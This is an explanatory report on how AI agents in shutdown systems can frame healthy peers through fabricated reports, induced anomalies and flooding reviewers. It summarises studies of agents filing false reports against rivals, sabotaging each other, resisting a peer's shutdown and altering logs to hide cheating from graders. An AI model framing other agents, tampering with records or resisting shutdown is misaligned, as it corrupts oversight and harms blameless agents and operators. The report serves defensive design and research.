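# False accusations and framing as attacks on systems in which AI agents shut down other AI agents

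## How can one AI agent get another shut down, and where can this go wrong?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools that let it read files, run code, send messages or spend money. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share work. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) adds that the agents have delegated authority over tools, share a lasting memory, and coordinate by writing to one another. Anthropic's manual *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a small system of this kind, an experimental feature of the company's programming assistant. A lead session hands out work to several teammates, each a separate copy of the assistant, and the teammates take tasks from a common list and leave messages in each other's mailboxes.

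Agents break down, and some do harm, so a designer may let one agent report another, cut its access or have it switched off. Peer termination is the shutting down, removal or lasting exclusion of one AI agent on the report or decision of other AI agents. The same power works against a healthy agent if somebody frames it, which means getting an innocent agent judged faulty or harmful.

In an invented example, ten AI agents run a warehouse. Agent 1 books deliveries in, Agent 2 keeps the stock count, Agent 5 audits the others' work, and most of the rest handle packing, returns and invoices. Agents 3 and 8 both plan routes for the robots that fetch goods from the shelves, and the owner sends more orders to whichever ships faster. Agent 8 pursues its share of orders harder than the owner intended, and it would get all of them if Agent 3 were shut down.

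### The four parts of a shutdown

Every shutdown system needs rules for who reports a problem, what counts as evidence, who decides whether to shut an agent down, and who carries out the shutdown. On a normal day in the warehouse, Agent 2 notices that Agent 3 has been sending robots to empty shelves for an hour and files a report. The evidence is the robots' movement log. A verifier (the model, program or person that checks a report before anyone acts on it) reads the log and concludes that Agent 3 is faulty. A control program then withdraws Agent 3's passwords and ends its process.

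One component can fill several of these roles, and in a simple system a single program fills them all. The roles can also belong to different organisations. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* gives the example of an agent inside purchased business software, where it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to stop it.

It helps to consider the report, the evidence and the decision separately, because each can fail without the others. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff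 wrongly decided that the test could continue, even though they had received the report and the evidence was sound.

In that case the verifier missed a faulty agent, but the error that matters for framing is condemning a healthy one. Two rates track these errors separately. Suppose that two of the ten warehouse agents are faulty and eight are healthy. The verifier identifies one of the faulty agents, misses the other, and condemns one of the healthy agents. Its true positive rate, the share of faulty agents that it correctly identifies, is 1/2. Its false positive rate, the share of healthy agents that it wrongly judges faulty, is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. Even at that rate, one of the two agents it shut down was healthy.

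Real monitors can have low true positive rates. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) summarises Anthropic's test of the automated monitoring around its model Claude Opus 4.6, which used 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in all ten. Results like these will make people want a more sensitive monitor, but such a monitor will usually flag more innocent agents too.

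### What companies have actually built

In late 2026, most kill switches in use still rely on a person, a fixed rule, or a monitor outside the group of working agents to trigger them, rather than on a peer agent.

CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch is a clear example of a switch that a human controls. The American cybersecurity company began selling it on November 3, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. When an authorised administrator triggers it, the software stops the agent, keeps it from restarting on the same machine or group of machines, cuts its access to the company network and records each action in an audit trail. JetStream Security's *The JetStream AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes a similar switch, which an administrator triggers by clicking a button on the agent's page. Some switches can stop many agents at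 once. The one in Straiker's *How to Stop Rogue AI Agents* can revoke a single agent's tools or take a whole fleet offline, and MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, lets an operator halt anything from one request to an entire company account. In the warehouse, a mistaken fleet-wide stop would shut down all ten of the owner's agents.

False accusations can still be a problem when a human controls the shutdown, because the human has to learn from somewhere which agent to stop. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga said of CrowdStrike's product that stopping an agent is easier than "knowing which one to stop" and doing so in time. If the administrator relies on software alerts, anyone who can influence those alerts can influence the administrator's decision.

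OpenAI's procedure is about halfway between human and automatic control. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, AI monitors read the reasoning and actions of models in training and testing, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Humans still decide, but the rule requires proof that the alert is false, not proof that it is true. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically when paged staff do not respond, and Axios quotes its larger goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

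Other products can act automatically when a measurement crosses a set threshold. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a kill switch for business workflow software that counts how often the same record, such as a support ticket, triggers the same agent. The default threshold is met when 25 different records each trigger the agent five times in 24 hours, on three consecutive days. By default, the software only sends warning emails. If the customer chooses the stricter mode, it disables the trigger on the third day without asking anyone. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Trust3 AI's Agent DOS can act as soon as an agent's security score falls below a set threshold.

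A design on the architecture blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses scores more gradually. An agent with a score of 91 or more has full access, while one between 41 and 70 needs a person's approval for high-risk actions. An agent loses its access tier immediately when its safety score drops below a floor or when the system detects an injection, meaning a hostile instruction hidden in the material the agent reads. To regain the tier, it must keep its score above the promotion threshold for a whole observation period. This is sensible when the agent is dangerous, but it also means that a brief success in framing an agent does damage that lasts much longer.

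Nvidia's Sentry, unveiled in September 2026, is the most automatic system of the group. It runs on a separate processor on the only path between an agent and its language model, so the agent cannot switch it off. NVIDIA (2026) describes specialised AI models that classify the agent's communications and look for drift in its behaviour, with hardware that can contain an agent within milliseconds. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Quarantine here means reversibly restricting an agent's access while someone examines the report. Sentry needs supported hardware, so it will not monitor every agent soon. Its classifiers act only as guards and neither work with nor compete against the agents they monitor.

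Claude Code's agent teams come closest to letting one working agent shut down another. When the user asks, the lead agent sends a teammate a shutdown request, which the teammate can accept or refuse with an explanation. Anthropic turns agent teams off by default. Being able to refuse gives an innocent agent a chance to defend itself, but it gives a harmful agent the same chance, and a human still has to initiate the request. Full peer termination, in which agents act as accusers and judges, is therefore mostly limited to research systems, though products seem to be heading towards it. Current systems already have weaknesses in how they handle evidence, because an automatic threshold or a tired administrator can be wrong about an agent regardless of who reported it.

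### Three ways to frame a healthy agent

Agent 8 cannot simply switch Agent 3 off. It has to work through the four parts, and there are three routes.

An agent can get another shut down by fabricating reports, logs or messages that describe misconduct that did not happen. Agent 8 might falsely report that Agent 3 has been sending goods to the wrong address and attach an altered shipping log. The attack succeeds if the verifier believes the false report and evidence. Language-model agents have already behaved this way in experiments. Misaligned agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) filed false reports against competitors when doing so benefited them, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested a pair of colluding agents that praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest.

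The Hugging Face incident offers a weaker hint, but one from the real world. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. None of the observed attempts changed the logs that graders and monitors ultimately see. The models were hiding their own conduct and didn't accuse anyone, so this was not framing. Still, an agent willing to falsify a record to clear itself has most of what it needs to falsify one against a rival, if it can access the record.

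The second route is an induced anomaly, in which an attacker provokes a healthy agent into odd behaviour that is real but misleading, without forging anything. Suppose Agent 8 holds back stock figures that Agent 3 needs, and Agent 3 keeps asking for them. The traffic log then accurately shows a jump in Agent 3's requests. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends watching for this kind of signal, such as spikes in call rates, large and unusual data pulls, and repeated permission denials. These signals are reasonable to watch, but each can have a cause outside the agent that displays it.

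Induced anomalies attack the step from evidence to decision, because the verifier correctly sees what happened but blames the wrong agent. Sentry relies on what the hardware observes rather than on the agent's own account, which protects well against a peer's false testimony. It protects much less well against induced anomalies, because the observation is true. One agent could plausibly push another off course. OpenAI's list of causes for the Hugging Face incident includes messages between models that led the recipients to deviate from their goals, although nobody sent those messages to get the recipients shut down.

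The third route is flooding, which targets the shutdown decision by sending more reports or alarms than the system can check. Say the warehouse owner adopts a rule like OpenAI's, and the one clerk on the night shift can examine four alerts in half an hour. Agent 8 triggers forty. The clerk clears four, and under the rule she must pause the agents flagged in the other thirty-six, whether or not the alerts are valid. If those include all ten agents, the warehouse stops, and Agent 8 has achieved a denial of service, an attack meant to make a useful system unavailable.

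The owner could choose the reverse rule and let unexamined reports lapse. Agent 3 would then survive the flood of reports, but so would any agent that was really faulty, and a harmful agent could start a flood so that reports against it lapsed. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which humans must approve what agents do. They expect attackers to overwhelm reviewers with requests, or to time a request for when nobody is on duty, and they recommend that unanswered requests fail. Their list of threats began with a generative model prompted to reason like an attacker, followed by an expert check, so it is better evidence of what could happen than of what has happened. Their default suits approvals, because refusing an action is usually safe. A shutdown has no such obvious default, because leaving a dangerous agent running is unsafe and stopping a healthy one is what the attacker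 wanted.

### Who would do it, and who merely errs

Agent 8 is a misaligned insider because it belongs to the warehouse owner but pursues something the owner did not ask for. Insiders are in the best position to frame other agents. Agent 8 may share a memory with its victim, know which signals the verifier counts, and have a record of honest reports. It may also gain more by removing Agent 5, the auditor, than by removing its rival, if Agent 5 is the agent most likely to catch it.

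In a variation on this example, Agent 8 belongs to a competitor. Two haulage firms might each run an agent in the warehouse, with the owner's permission, and compete for the same loads. When Agent 8 gets Agent 3 excluded, it is then doing what its own firm wants, or at least what the firm rewards. The firm might also secretly register several agents under different names, known as Sybil identities, so that one accusation seems to come from many witnesses.

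An outsider has no agent in the system, so if only members can file reports, the outsider must work through material that members read, such as emails, web pages and delivery notes. Induced anomalies are the natural choice. If the detector in the AWS design reacts to the mere presence of a hostile instruction, a single message could make an agent lose its tier, even if the agent correctly ignored it. An outsider also may not care which agent is shut down. Someone who wants the warehouse closed for a day can target whichever agent is easiest to frame.

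All three attackers might also trigger the shutdown themselves, without accusing the target of anything. During the Hugging Face response, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. An agent with such an account on the right system could use a shutdown switch that the designers meant for humans. Ordinary account security is the defence against this attack, which bypasses whoever is authorised to make the decision. Framing instead causes the authorised decision-maker to decide wrongly.

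An agent can also accuse another falsely by mistake, which is different from framing it. If a broken scanner shows Agent 2 that a full shelf is empty, Agent 2 may wrongly report Agent 3 in good faith. ServiceNow built its switch with accidents in mind, such as a badly configured trigger that can process the same incident five or more times a day, across dozens of records. The software counts how often the trigger fires and cannot distinguish a configuration error from sabotage.

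The result for Agent 3 is the same whether a false report is a mistake or deliberate framing, but the difference matters to the owner. Honest mistakes affect whichever agent is near the broken scanner, and they stop when somebody fixes it. Someone framing an agent picks the victim, watches what the verifier accepts and tries again. The false positive rate that the owner measured over a month without framing may therefore be far too low for an agent that is being targeted. The owner also can't simply punish every false report, because that would teach Agent 2 to keep quiet the next time it sees an empty shelf.

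## Do AI agents falsely accuse their rivals?

In simulations, some AI agents falsely accuse their rivals even when nobody has told them to. The most direct evidence comes from *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, in which Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, let competing language-model agents report each other. Under the simplest version of their rules, a single report permanently removed the accused agent, and nobody checked whether the report was true.

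### Three competitions with a reporting tool

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated environments. In the first, 16, 32 or 64 marketing agents advertise products on a social media platform. Each round, every agent writes a post, and 64 simulated users (also language models) each vote for a favourite or abstain. An agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. In the second, 16, 32 or 64 chatbot services compete in pairs to answer a user's request, and a panel of five simulated users picks each winner. In the third, between 4 and 20 fishing agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent may catch up to 100 fish a round and the remaining fish breed, but if fewer than 100 are left, the fishery closes for everybody.

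The agents in each environment have to follow written norms, which the researchers adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. An agent that sees a rival break a norm can file a report that names the rival and gives a reason. The researchers told every agent that reporting violations was its responsibility and that a report might get the target banned. A banned agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. The remaining agents see a list of who is banned but never learn who filed which report, so the victim's allies don't know which agent to retaliate against for a false accusation.

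Each run lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting with eight random seeds, which vary the chance events in the simulation. Half of the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. They used 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure computer code, none related to reporting, marketing or fish. Earlier researchers had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The good agents got the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so a difference between the two groups should come from the content of the examples.

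The other bad agents were ordinary models given hostile instructions of three strengths. The mildest version told the agent to win at any cost and ignore ethics, but didn't mention reports. A stronger version hinted that norm enforcement was a way to get rid of competitors, and the strongest explicitly told the agent to use the reporting tool for this. An agent that frames a rival after reading either of the last two is mostly following instructions. The fine-tuned agents and those given the mildest prompt are more relevant to whether agents come up with false accusations by themselves.

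The study counted a report as false if a separate judging model, GPT-5 mini, had not flagged the reported agent for breaking a norm. The count therefore includes honest mistakes. It probably also includes some true reports, because GPT-5 mini was lenient. It missed between 20 and 24 percent of the agents that a better, more expensive judge considered violators.

### What the bad agents did with it

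In the marketing and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were false substantially more often than the good agents' reports. One bad marketing agent wrote that it would be a good idea to report anyone promoting similar products "to eliminate competition", and another decided to report a rival whose post about a loudspeaker might be drawing customers away. The researchers had a model sort 896 marketing transcripts by the reasoning around each report, and the bad agents linked their reports to getting rid of competitors far more often than the good agents did. This measure gives a lower bound on deliberate abuse, since an agent can have a motive without writing it down.

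In rare cases, bad agents went beyond the reporting tool and sent private messages asking others to report a third agent, or threatened to report a competitor. In the warehouse, Agent 8 might ask Agent 2 to back up its complaint about Agent 3. If Agent 2 agreed, Agent 8 would have a real witness and less need for Sybil identities.

In the marketing and chatbot settings, telling agents to win at any cost raised their rate of false reports only modestly. They came close to the fine-tuned agents' rate only when the prompt hinted at using reports against rivals. In the fishing setting, that first instruction alone raised the rate far above that of the fine-tuned agents.

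To measure the damage, Ye and Steinhardt compared how quickly agents that had broken a norm disappeared with how quickly agents that had not broken one did. Random removal would score 1. At a score of 2, the system loses violators roughly twice as fast as innocent agents, relative to the size of each group, and below 1 it loses the innocent faster. These are the scores when any report removes its target:

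| How the researchers made the bad agents | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated bad data | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Prompt to win at any cost | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Prompt with a hint about reports | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Prompt to misuse reports | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

With fine-tuned agents among the chatbots, the owner of the system could have done almost as well by picking agents at random. The scores near 2 for the mildest prompt look better, probably because these agents broke the norms so often that true reports caught many of them, but good agents still lost their places. In fishing, false reports under the mildest prompt eliminated most of the agents within three rounds.

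Some of this damage comes from the removal rule, which accepts reports without checking them. The same researchers got better results from rules that check reports and keep track of who files false ones. But the rule did not cause everything, since an agent came up with the idea of reporting a competitor over a loudspeaker in its own reasoning.

The finding also held for agents fine-tuned from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They filed more false reports than accurate ones in marketing and chatbots, and mostly accurate ones in fishing. At least in marketing, the bad agents filed more false reports and the good agents filed more accurate ones when the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 10,000 to 20,000.

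After fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, neither group filed any reports. Ye and Steinhardt say the agents had too little training to use the tool coherently. That explanation seems odd, because a model after so little fine-tuning should be close to the original, which could already follow instructions. Perhaps the fine-tuning made both groups more likely to report. If so, it partly explains the total number of reports in the main experiment. The gap between good and bad agents is harder to explain this way, because both groups had the same amount of training.

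### Did the agents calculate?

The fishing results need an explanation. Why would the same fine-tuned agents that lied about rival marketers mostly tell the truth about rival fishers?

Ye and Steinhardt think that the agents were being strategic, adapting their accusations to whatever benefited them in each environment. In marketing, honest and dishonest competitors both take votes from an agent, so a false report against either is useful. In fishing, the agents that break the norms are mostly the ones that overfish, which threatens everybody's catch, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real offenders.

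One simpler explanation is that fishing had more offenders. In the transcripts the researchers checked, the judge flagged 31 percent of marketing agents at some point and 55 percent of fishing agents, so an agent that picked its targets at random would be right far more often in fishing. This can't fully explain the difference, because the judge also flagged 56 percent of the chatbot agents, and the fine-tuned agents still accused many innocent chatbots.

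The chatbot agents, however, had an extra prompt. In early trials they rarely thought about reporting, so the researchers added a reminder to consider together how to climb the leaderboard and whether the last opponent had broken a norm that they should report. Good agents got the same reminder and rarely filed false reports, so it does not produce abuse by itself. But it led agents already inclined to misbehave to consider winning and reporting together, and the fishing agents had no such reminder. The results for marketing and fishing may therefore differ partly because the share of offenders was different, and the results for chatbots and fishing may differ partly because of the extra prompt.

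The agents also had different information, which made accurate accusations easier for the fishing agents. Every fishing agent could see how much every other agent had caught in the previous round, so it could detect overfishing from the numbers. A marketing agent saw only the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts and had to judge whether a claim about someone else's product was deceptive. A chatbot saw its last opponent's answer.

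A deeper problem with the strategic reading is that truthful reporting wasn't the best strategy for a selfish fisher. With the researchers' settings, at most 225 fish regrow in a round, so twenty agents can take about 11 each without shrinking the stock, and ten agents can take about 22 each. Removing any rival, greedy or modest, therefore helps those who stay. A false report carried no penalty, so an agent that cared only about its catch should have reported nearly everybody.

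The agents with the mildest hostile prompt did something close to this. Ye and Steinhardt call their behaviour indiscriminate and contrast it with the fine-tuned agents' strategic restraint, but the two descriptions could just as well be swapped. The comparison is also confounded, because the fine-tuned agents came from a version of Qwen3-Next that answers directly, while the prompted agents came from a version that reasons at length first.

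Competition also had little effect on how often the bad agents filed false reports. The rate stayed about the same at every group size, even though an agent that removes one of 15 rivals gains a larger share of the votes than one that removes one of 63. It stayed steady too when marketing agents could see more of their rivals' posts. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may be worth filing whenever an agent loses nothing by filing them, or that the models may be too crude to adjust to competition, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

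The transcripts are good evidence that some agents knowingly reported innocent rivals to gain an advantage, but the fishing results are weak evidence that the agents worked out where lying would help them.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates payoffs from other motives more clearly. In its experiment, 50 language-model agents played researchers at a simulated conference, and each reviewed papers that competed with its own. A reviewer could give a rival's paper an honest score or a score two levels lower. The lower score carried a 1 percent risk of an audit and a two-round suspension. In games without alliances, reviewers marked rivals down in 10 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the model and the submission rules. Members of an informal alliance of five did so in 75 to 80 percent of cases with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and in 30 to 32 percent with Qwen3.7-Flash.

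Alliance members have a reason to sabotage outsiders, because a place that an outsider loses may go to an ally. Li and colleagues removed this incentive by telling members to count only their own papers. DeepSeek members still marked down 39 percent of rivals, while reviewers outside the alliance marked down 12 percent. For Qwen, the figures were 26 and 15 percent. A simple program that maximised its own acceptances under the same rules showed no such gap, so something about belonging to a group made the language models harsher than their payoffs required.

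The researchers had given the agents the option of marking down papers, which is milder than accusing somebody of misconduct. Still, the result matters to anyone who hopes to stop framing by removing the incentive for it. If some of the agents' hostility doesn't come from calculating what they would gain, changing the incentives will not remove that part.

### Three agents with conflicting orders

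Agents can turn on each other without bad training or a hostile prompt. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model, each running on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python program, and each agent had orders to translate it into a different language from the other two. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran each group for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

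The agents had been given routine software tasks that happened to be incompatible, so each kept finding that something had undone its progress. Every model that Anthropic tested soon wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Though nobody had asked for sabotage, the agents then disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

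These agents had no reporting tool and no verifier to persuade. They used their administrator access to lock each other out directly. The Opus agent used its disguise to hide, and there is no sign that it was trying to get its rival blamed. But the disguise would have led an investigator who trusted the program's label to attribute the Rust agent's conduct to the TypeScript agent, just as fabricated evidence would.

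The agents were mistaken about each other's motives, so if they had been able to file reports, many would presumably have accused the others of sabotage, at first in good faith. Three such accusations would not have been independent evidence, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a software project the same name.

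Many of the conflicts ended peacefully. Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or nothing was settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were mostly settled within two hours.

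In many of the successful runs, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. They apologised in notes attached to their code, removed the malicious scripts and asked for a human to step in. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up their original task. In one contest, however, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust.

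The 98 percent figure describes only how the runs ended. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace with them. This was possible because the locked-out agents were still running on their own machines and could negotiate once they regained access. If they had been shut down, they could not have negotiated. The more capable models also took forceful action sooner, so their later willingness to make peace may not help an agent they shut down in the first ten minutes.

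### Agents that protect their peers, or accuse them rightly

In other 2026 experiments, AI models protected each other instead. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, all eight models tested tried to save another model from shutdown without being asked, for example by disabling the shutdown process or putting deliberate errors in their answers. They did so even for peers that had been uncooperative, though more often for cooperative ones.

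Agents also accuse peers that have actually done wrong. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind ran a large group of mathematics agents in which 9 percent ignored their instructions and did things such as exploiting a loophole to cheat, and another 5 percent joined in after hesitating. About 24 percent refused and blew the whistle, for instance by warning the others about the cheats, filing bug reports or proposing a fix. The other 62 percent never noticed the cheating. Making reporting harder in order to stop agents like Agent 8 will also make it harder for these whistleblowers.

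### From simulations to deployed agents

None of these experiments shows how often deployed agents will frame each other. Ye and Steinhardt filled half of every population with bad agents, reminded every agent each round how to report, did not penalize false reports, and removed reported agents without checking the accusations. A company that runs ten well-behaved agents under a human administrator differs on all these points. Ye and Steinhardt's result does show that a model can learn to misbehave from insecure code and bad advice, and then misuse a reporting tool that did not appear in its training. That is enough reason not to assume that agents will report honestly.

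Small changes to the instructions could also change the numbers a lot. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes a Google DeepMind study of earlier experiments in which models had schemed to avoid their own shutdown. The scheming fell to almost nothing when the prompts didn't stress how important the model's goal was, and companies rarely write prompts that do. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts had not stressed goals, so this explanation doesn't account for peer protection. Whether it accounts for false reports is an open question. The marketing agents were explicitly told to maximise engagement, so it would be worth repeating the experiment without that instruction and counting the false reports again.

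The choice of model matters at least as much. The turf wars went from mostly force or stalemate to almost entirely truce within a few generations of one company's models. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS-120B were a year old by late 2026, and newer models may not file false reports at the same rate. A newer model could be less inclined to lie about a rival but better at lying when it does.

In some respects, the simulations gave agents less opportunity to frame rivals than a real system would. Agents in the reporting experiment could remember only the last five rounds. They could give a written reason for an accusation but could not alter logs, and each reported under a single name. A deployed agent may have file access, lasting memory and weeks to learn what the verifier accepts. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the turf-war experiment, but it does not describe the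 incident.

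## Do AI judges believe false accusations?

AI judges often believe false accusations, especially when they already trust the accuser. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find and vote out the players who are secretly wolves. Wolves benefit when villagers are blamed, so much of the game consists of framing.

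### Trust in the accuser

Language models played 200 seven-player games of Werewolf. The researchers collected 1,224 messages in which one player said they suspected another or called them a wolf. They then put 40 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, in the position of a villager who had followed the game up to each message. The models ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

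Each model first rated the accuser and the accused on a scale from -3 (strongly a villager) to +3 (strongly a wolf). It then read the message and reported how far each rating had shifted, again between -3 and +3. A shift of +1 means the model moved a player one step closer to wolf.

When a model trusted the accuser (a rating of -2 or -3), its rating of the accused shifted by 0.94 if the accuser was really a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf. The models gave no more weight to accusations from their own side than to those from the side with a reason to lie.

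Some of this is unavoidable, because a judge that has wrongly come to trust a wolf has no obvious reason to discount what the wolf says next. The real mistake was trusting the wolf earlier. But an attacker could build up such trust in order to frame another agent. For example, Agent 8 could file accurate reports for a month and then a false one about Agent 3. Yang and colleagues warn of this kind of attack, in which someone first earns an agent's trust and then feeds it misleading material.

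A direct accusation also moved the accuser's own rating towards innocence, by an average of 0.51 for villagers and 0.34 for wolves. A wolf who called someone a wolf outright shifted the target's rating by 0.74, compared with 0.30 for a wolf who only hinted at it.

Larger models were better at resisting accusers they already distrusted. When a distrusted wolf accused someone, models with up to 4 billion parameters still shifted 0.30 towards believing the accusation, while models with at least 30 billion shifted 0.12 the other way and became more suspicious of the accuser. Larger models were no better at resisting a trusted wolf, who shifted the largest models 1.00 towards believing the accusation and the smallest 0.72.

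The study did not include closed frontier models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which may behave differently. It also used a single game in which everyone expects accusations. Finally, it showed each model its earlier rating before asking for the shift, which may have influenced the model's answer.

An experiment with older models shows how an AI judge can treat an accusation as evidence. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) asked GPT-4-Turbo to read transcripts of Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf, and name the two culprits. It got both right in only 8 percent of transcripts, compared with 2 percent for random guessing. In one game it picked an innocent player called Ronny, partly because several players had voted against him and partly because he had defended himself and accused others. If a judge reasons this way, each accusation makes the next one more credible, and denying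 it makes the accused look guiltier.

### Auditors that repeat the accusation

Werewolf players have little evidence except each other's words. A verifier usually has some records too, so it should be harder to fool. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested an auditor in a simulated supply chain of six agents, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. In half of the runs, Arslan planted a defect at one step, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent filed a report in which it could raise an alarm and name the step where it thought the problem began. The auditor, a separate language model, then read the reports, with instructions that there might be no defect.

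The auditor's false positive rate depended almost entirely on whether an agent had raised an alarm. When every agent stayed silent, the auditor accused nobody in any of 7,996 clean runs. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4 percent of clean runs if the agents were copies of GPT-4.1 Mini, and in 62.6 percent if they were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the Haiku runs, the auditor claimed a defect more often after a false alarm (74.7 percent) than when a defect existed (40.4 percent), although only 281 of these runs contained a false alarm.

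These false alarms were honest mistakes, so the rates could well be higher under deliberate framing.

Arslan traced much of the problem to the line in the reports where an agent named the step it suspected. In runs with a real defect where no GPT-4.1 Mini agent had suggested the right step, the auditor found that step 4.1 percent of the time when it read the reports and 60.3 percent of the time when it read the raw documentation. Deleting only that line from the reports raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1 to 45.2 percent.

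But when the agents were right, deleting the line cut the auditor's accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 percent. The gain of about 41 points when the agents are wrong and the loss of about 15 when they are right cancel out if the agents are wrong in roughly 26 percent of cases. If they are wrong more often than that, hiding the accuser's conclusion is better overall. In a second simulation, of a software delivery chain, hiding it did no measurable harm.

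More capable auditors had the same weakness. When the agents had missed the true source, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 5 to 46 percent of runs with the line and 24.5 to 76.5 percent of runs without it, depending on the auditor and the agents.

The wording of the question also affected the results. When an earlier version of the prompt included the premise that somebody had introduced a defect, the auditor accepted this premise in 62.3 percent of clean, silent runs with the GPT agents and 83.3 percent with the Claude agents. An owner who asks a verifier which of the ten warehouse agents is at fault makes the same kind of assumption, so the verifier will probably name one even if none is at fault.

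For the warehouse, this suggests giving the verifier the robots' movement log without Agent 8's opinion of Agent 3. This would not help if Agent 8 had altered the log, a problem that signed records would address.

A similar problem arises when AI models predict court judgments, because many descriptions of criminal cases are effectively written by the accuser. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean courts in which the defendant was innocent. The best earlier method, a model trained partly on made-up cases with innocent defendants, wrongly found 82.93 percent of these defendants guilty. The rate fell to 16.69 percent when Jeong and Lee had a second copy of a small open model act as a defence lawyer, looking for reasonable doubt at each stage of the judgment.

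On a separate set of cases, adding the lawyer to the same procedure cut wrongful convictions from 53 to 11 percent but raised wrongful acquittals from 4 to 34 percent. Jeong and Lee accept that the lawyer mostly makes the judge less willing to convict and does little to improve its reasoning. That trade-off may be right for a criminal court, but it is less clearly right for deciding whether to shut down an AI agent, because a wrongful acquittal leaves a dangerous agent running.

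### Why general suspicion does not solve this

A judge could simply believe less of what other agents tell it, but two of Anthropic's experiments show why that would not be enough.

In the first experiment, a listening agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It could not see the routes itself and relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said, and a careful listener could work out whom to ignore. Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time at higher lying rates, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to as low as 62 percent.

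In the second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option. The decisive facts in favour of the better one were divided among the agents, with each fact known to only one of them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Some agents never mentioned the facts only they knew, or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

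Greater suspicion helps a verifier reject false accusations but makes it worse at accepting true defenses. Suppose Agent 8 falsely claims that Agent 3 is misdirecting goods, Agent 2 truthfully reports that a broken scanner caused the trouble, and no other agent supports either claim. A verifier that requires a second agent to support every claim will reject both Agent 8's lie and the one fact that clears Agent 3. A more trusting verifier will accept both.

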